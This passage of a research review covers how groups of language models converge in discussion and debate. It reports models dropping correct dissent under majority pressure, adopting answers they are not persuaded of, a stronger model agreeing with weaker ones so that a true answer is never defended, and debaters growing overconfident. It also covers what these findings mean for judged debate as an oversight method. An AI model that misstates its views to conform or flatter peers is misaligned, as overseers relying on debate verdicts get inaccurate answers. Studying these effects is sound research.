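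Dissent disappeared over three rounds of discussion, whether or not the majority was right. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of these. Afterward, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and no model dissented on any of them. Unanimous correct verdicts also rose, from about 107 to 267, so the loss of dissent on wrong verdicts does not by itself show that false verdicts had become more persuasive. In one case, a model that had found a real bug withdrew its objection, citing the other reviewers' verdict and making no new point about the code.

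The sample overstates how much the models agreed. It excludes just over half of the programs because of unreadable answers, mostly from one model, and the models had disagreed more about those programs. The pattern was the same without that model. In a smaller test on mathematics problems, unanimity also rose sharply after one round, from 73.8% to 97.2%, but that test did not repeat all the controls.

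### Giving in without being persuaded

A model can also adopt the majority's answer without being convinced. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of models that had given in to a group and found that they still represented the premise behind their original answer. A count of the models that switched therefore includes both those that were persuaded and those that only went along.

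Whether a model gives in can depend on whether it sees its own earlier answer. When the researchers hid that answer from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the rate at which it gave in rose from 8% to 89%, even though the arguments for the other side had not improved.

The initial majority also has a large advantage. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied groups of three models that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement. The final answer matched the initial majority's on 73% to 83% of questions, depending on the model. Unanimous wrong answers came most often from the initial majority. In twelve-round runs, few answers changed in the later rounds, so false answers had little chance to gain more support.

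### When the minority is right

Carro and colleagues found the most direct sign of an advantage for false answers. Their debates about little-known technologies did not reliably help individual model judges. In another experiment, panels of three or seven judges read a debate, gave separate verdicts and then discussed the question for three rounds. The researchers again instructed some judges to hold a true general belief and others a false one, and one side always outnumbered the other by one judge.

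Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others drew on five different models. The table shows how often judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers during the discussion.

| Panel | Correct judges who gave up the true answer | Incorrect judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
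| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the three-judge panels built from one model, judges who disagreed with the other two gave up a correct view more often than they corrected a wrong one. The opposite was true in mixed panels. The difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically significant with seven judges but not with three.

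In the single-model panels, correct minority judges had been slightly more confident than incorrect ones (81.5 against 78.7 on a 100-point scale), so a lack of confidence doesn't explain why correct judges gave in. Carro and colleagues suggest that false views may have been more persuasive, or that judges may have held more firmly to the false belief they had been given. The second possibility has little to do with debate, because it concerns how models follow instructions.

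Mixed panels may have done better partly because they were more accurate before the debate began. At that point, mixed panels of three judges were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for three copies of one model. The mixed judges also received different demographic personas, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of using different models. Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary.

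Being in the minority had a clearer effect on whether a judge changed its answer than being right or wrong did. In three-judge panels of one model, minority judges changed their answers 25.1% of the time and majority judges 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. All the discussions had three rounds, so these results don't show whether false views become more persuasive as a discussion gets longer.

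### Why accuracy can peak after a few rounds

Much of the success of these groups may come from voting. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cites evidence that discussion does not consistently beat a single model, and that voting before the discussion accounts for much of the gain attributed to several rounds.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, offer a mathematical account of why further rounds add less. They represent a model's belief as weights on the possible answers. In each round, the model adds weight based on the others' answers and on its own critique of the discussion. If the other models are on average as likely to be right as it is, their answers alone leave its expected belief in the truth unchanged. Any expected improvement has to come from the critique. With a constant advantage μ from the critique, the expected gain in round t is

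μ / (S + tC),

where S is the total weight at the start and C is the weight added per round. Suppose S and C are both 5 and μ is 0.5. The model's belief in the correct answer then rises by 5 percentage points in the first round, 3.3 in the second, 2.5 in the third and 2 in the fourth. The total gain grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Meanwhile, the models read increasingly similar material and their answers become more alike, which makes voting less useful. If N models' answers have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

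N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.7. This number enters an upper limit on the group's error rate, so the theory allows accuracy to fall but doesn't prove that it will.

A group's majority vote can become less accurate even as its members become more accurate. Suppose five models answer a two-option question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If discussion raises each model's accuracy to 75% but makes them all give the same answer, the majority's accuracy falls to 75%. Group accuracy can therefore decline in later rounds even when false arguments are losing support.

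Liu and colleagues found such a rise and fall on three of four sets of mathematics problems, using groups of five copies of small Qwen models. They also trained models to answer after reading two earlier solutions, which often gave conflicting answers. After this extra training, one round of discussion raised the average accuracy of their largest model, which has eight billion parameters, from 56.7% to 61.6%. Without the extra training, a round lowered it from 54.2% to 53.6%. So a group's gain from discussion depends partly on how well its members can criticise what they read.

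In the pilot for *When Order Matters*, groups of two weaker models and one stronger model discussed 50 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose, then levelled off after round four without later falling. Unanimity followed much the same pattern. The pilot had no condition in which the models reconsidered alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from hearing arguments.

### Correct answers that nobody defends

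The main experiment in *When Order Matters* varied who spoke first over four rounds. When the stronger model and the weaker ones started with different answers and the group chose one of those answers, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% of the time if it spoke last. Group accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

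In one example, the question was how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small part that fixes a wheel to a shaft. On its own, the stronger model correctly answered that the dimensions depend on the diameter of the shaft. In the group, after two weaker models chose the thickness of the key, the stronger model immediately agreed, so the correct answer never came up in the discussion.

The researchers then prompted the stronger model to be less agreeable. This time it defended the shaft diameter, and both weaker models adopted that answer in round two. In the original discussion, the group had settled on the false answer without any model arguing for the true one. Across all the questions, the prompt made the stronger model's answer prevail 9.6 percentage points more often and raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

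### Debaters who grow more confident on both sides

Models behave differently when they have to defend a side. In the main experiments of *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models argued assigned sides of policy motions over three rounds and privately estimated their chances of winning after each speech. Their average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. By the end of 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

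Models also became more confident of winning when they debated copies of themselves, with confidence rising from 64.1% to 75.2%, so unequal opponents can't explain the increase. Even when the researchers told models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their estimates rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Asking models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about 3 percentage points.

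This setup resembles a judged debate more closely than the group discussions do, but the motions had no true answer. The incorrect debater would gain an advantage only if its confidence rose faster than the correct debater's or influenced the judge more.

### What carries over to a judged debate

Majority pressure mostly does not apply to a judged debate, because each answer has one speaker and the judge does not count supporters. Assigning sides also gives the true answer a defender in every round, although that defender may argue badly. Unlike the stronger model in the engineering example, a correct debater cannot switch sides.

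The pressure can return if several judges discuss their verdict. Carro and colleagues found that the single-model panels of three were 53.8% accurate when they took a majority vote without discussion, and 44.0% accurate when the judges had to agree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that panels of different models that voted separately were usually more consistent than their best member, while judges that debated one another were mostly less consistent than a single judge. This was true of a small Qwen model with either one or two rounds of discussion. The second result is about consistency rather than accuracy, but both results favour collecting separate verdicts.

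When researchers ask the same judge for a verdict after every round, the judge might change its answer simply because it is asked again, even if the new speeches didn't persuade it. Asking it to reconsider an unchanged transcript would show how often this happens. But this effect can't explain the decline that Khan and colleagues found in longer debates, because their judges gave verdicts only on finished transcripts.
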